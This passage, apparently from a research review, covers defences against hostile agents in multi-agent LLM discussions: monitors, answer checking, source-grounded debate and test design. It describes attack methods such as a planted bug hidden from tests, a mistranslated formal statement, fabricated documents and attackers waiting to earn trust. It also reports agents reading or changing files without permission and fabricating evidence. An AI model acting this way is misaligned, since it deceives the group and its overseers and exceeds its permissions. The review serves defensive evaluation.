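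A filter that drops the least popular answer has the same problem. A stronger model added to the discussion is most useful when it alone has the right answer, but the filter would then remove its reply. Training the monitor on normal discussions among the same mixture of models might reduce the monitor's problem, but it wouldn't help the filter.

False alarms also weaken the defences that come after the monitor. Seven fully connected agents are 4-robust, which meets the condition for Self-Anchored Consensus with F = 3. If the monitor removes one agent, the remaining six are only 3-robust. That is enough if the removed agent was hostile, because F can then drop to 2. If the removed agent was honest, three hostile agents may remain, and the condition no longer holds. A false alarm can also turn a correct four-to-three vote into a tie by excluding an honest agent that voted for the right answer.

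Combining defences that make agents harder to influence can produce a discussion in which no agent changes its answer. Self-Anchored Consensus made agreement harder to reach in Ju and colleagues' number game, and agents trained only to resist persuasion also reject good corrections. A group that uses both this method and this training may gain so little from discussion that it would do better to vote on its first answers.

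### The cost in model calls

A discussion among n agents over T rounds takes n(1 + T) calls to a language model, so seven agents need 28 calls for three rounds. The table shows what each defence adds for a group of this size.

| Defence | Extra calls |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, median or trimmed mean | 0 |
| Agents trained to resist persuasion | 0, after the training |
| Different models in place of copies | 0, though the price per call may change |
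| Monitor that uses a small text encoder | 0, apart from running the encoder |
| Language model that sorts free-text answers before a vote | 1 |
| Language model that reads all the replies before each round | 3 |
| Language model that reads each reply separately before each round | 21 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 21 |
| Ten warm-up questions for trust weights | 70, once |
| Vote on first answers, with no discussion | −21 |

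A group that uses Self-Anchored Consensus and a monitor that reads each reply separately needs 70 calls, two and a half times the 28 that an undefended group needs. A group with trained agents, an encoder-based monitor and a majority vote still needs only 28. Calls also differ in length. A scoring call may return only a few numbers, but the model must first read every reply it scores.

### Checking the answer itself

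Some answers can be checked without relying on the agents' arguments. If an agent claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication shows whether that is true, although finding the factors takes a search. When such a check exists, a hostile agent can waste the group's time but can't easily get a wrong answer accepted.

The system can check computer code by running it on test cases. It has to run the program rather than rely on a model's judgement, because when Ebrahimi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a judge, it often approved broken programs even though it could read the tests. Tests catch accidental errors better than planted ones. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests, but if an attacker confines the error to one input in 10,000, the chance is 99%. The tests should also come from someone outside the group, or the attacker could help write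 tests that its own program passes.

A machine-checked proof covers every case instead of a sample. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the rules, no matter who the author is or how persuasive they are. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the original question, so a hostile agent could translate the question into an easier one and prove that instead. A trusted person or program should settle the formal statement before the discussion begins.

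An attacker who can make more attempts is more likely to get past an imperfect check. If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers and an attacker can submit 50 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk.

### Discussions grounded in sources

Factual questions seldom allow a proof, but agents can look things up. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, had two agents discuss whether a claim was true, false or impossible to settle from the evidence. One agent searched a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searched the web. In later rounds, each agent read the other's reply, could change its search terms, and retrieved three documents before answering again. A language model then scored each answer for relevance and for faithfulness:

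```
faithfulness = statements that the retrieved documents support / all statements in the answer
```

The discussion ended early if the agents agreed and both had high enough scores. Otherwise, a judge decided after three rounds, using the discussion, the documents and the scores.

With GPT-4o mini and four sets of 200 claims, this procedure was right 71.0% of the time on average. An existing form of discussion without sources scored 52.9%, and another that retrieved documents only once, before the discussion, scored 68.0%, so most of the improvement seems to come from having documents. Using two different sources also helped, since the same procedure scored about 63% when both agents used the same tool.

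Jeong and colleagues did not include a hostile agent, and their faithfulness score would offer limited protection against one. It measures whether an answer matches the documents the agent retrieved, so an answer taken from a false document can score perfectly. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) stress that checking with external tools is only as reliable as the source of the feedback.

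A group can still reach the right answer despite a hostile majority if it compares the evidence. In a test by Liu and colleagues, three of five agents held fabricated documents and gave the same wrong name, while the other two held sound documents and gave the right one. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong name, but the coordinating model compared the evidence and chose correctly. Across the experiment's factual questions, planted documents misled groups 74% as often as they misled a single agent. But the groups read or changed files without permission, which the single agent never did in the same test.

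Agents can also create false evidence by accident. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a public experiment in which four agents from different companies were organising an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another was asked to find it and created an empty file with a matching name. The others took this file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using different models didn't prevent the mistake. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling generated files so agents can distinguish them from verified ones, and regularly checking shared facts against outside sources.

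Many questions cannot be checked decisively by the time the group has to answer. Nobody can verify a forecast until the event happens, though the result can later inform trust weights. A diagnosis may depend on tests that have not been done yet, and the answer to a legal question may depend on how a court will read an ambiguous rule. Hiring decisions and policy choices also involve judgements about what matters. In these cases, a system can still check quotations, calculations and reported facts, but a hostile agent can mislead the group through what it emphasises or leaves out.

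### Official guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends several overlapping layers of security rather than reliance on any single mechanism. It advises having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. It also recommends checking critical parts of an output against multiple sources, and testing with several simulated attackers or deliberate faults. In separate advice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the layers should protect messages between agents, among other things.

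The joint guidance recommends these measures but sets no minimum recall or maximum attack success rate. Some of the measures could also conflict. The agencies suggest lowering an agent's trust score after unusual behaviour, which could penalise an honest newcomer if a monitor mistakes its dissent for an attack. Approval by several agents also gives little protection if one can persuade the others.

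More specific US guidance is still in preparation. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project of the US standards institute NIST, will adapt existing security controls to AI, which US agencies now officially call "super intelligence". As of October 2026, multi-agent systems were one of its five proposed use cases, but its only draft was an outline for predictive AI.

### What a fair test needs

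A fair test needs an attacker who knows the whole defence and can practise against it. An attack that fails against a monitor and a filter separately may still exploit a weakness they share. Abedini and colleagues' attacker knew when the warm-up ended, and that knowledge changed the conclusion about fixed trust weights. The filters and trained agents in Ju and colleagues' study have not yet been tested against such an attacker.

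Researchers also need results with and without the attack, and with and without the defence. Liu and colleagues run each question twice with the same models, settings and number of rounds, changing only whether there is an attack. But answers vary by chance, so some would change from right to wrong even between two runs without an attack. Repeating the run without the attack would show how many.

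Low failure rates are especially uncertain when they are based on few questions. Liu and colleagues' 3.28% failure rate for GPT-6 Astra represents two failures in 61 questions, and the 6.90% for GPT-5 represents four in 58. The true rate for GPT-6 Astra could be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. The results support the conclusion that both models did better than GPT-4o, which failed on 15 of 53 questions, but they don't show which of the two is more resistant.

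Tests should vary the number of hostile agents and how they cooperate. When one, two or three out of five GPT-4o agents promoted a shared wrong answer, the group failed on 15%, 17% and 28% of questions. Three hostile agents that chose their wrong answers independently caused failures on only 11%. Three that told different things to different agents caused the fewest failures, at 6%, but they also caused the most unauthorised file access, in 74% of tasks, which a test that measured only accuracy would have missed.

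Both the hostile and the honest agents should run on current models, and researchers should check that the hostile agents do attack. GPT-5-mini refused every attack in the tests of AgentShield. If a model refuses to play the attacker in a discussion, the group will look secure even if its honest members are easy to persuade.

To evaluate a combination of defences, researchers need to know which layer stopped each attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* points out that a single success rate does not show this, because it counts an attack that one layer blocked the same as one that the model itself refused. Removing one defence at a time helps, but the results can mislead. If a monitor and trained agents stop the same attacks, removing either changes little, and both may look useless. It is better to record what the monitor would have blocked but let those attacks continue, which shows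 directly how many attacks defeat both layers.

Such tests are expensive. With 400 questions, three repetitions, runs with and without an attack, and 28 calls per discussion, testing one combination of defences takes 67,200 calls. Testing all 16 combinations of four defences takes about 1.1 million. Testing only the full set, no defence, and the four sets with one defence missing would reduce the total to about 400,000 calls, but it would reveal less about how the defences interact. Jeong and colleagues decided against large-scale repetition for their own discussions because of the cost.

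Some failures also take time to appear. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the complete system over many rounds, starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and then making the conditions more realistic. They suggest introducing faults such as contradictory tool results and corrupted messages, and planting known errors to see whether human reviewers catch them. An attacker may wait even longer, for example to earn trust before attacking. Among the benchmarks surveyed up to April 2026, Chu found none that tests attacks that build up over several sessions or stay dormant until something triggers them.
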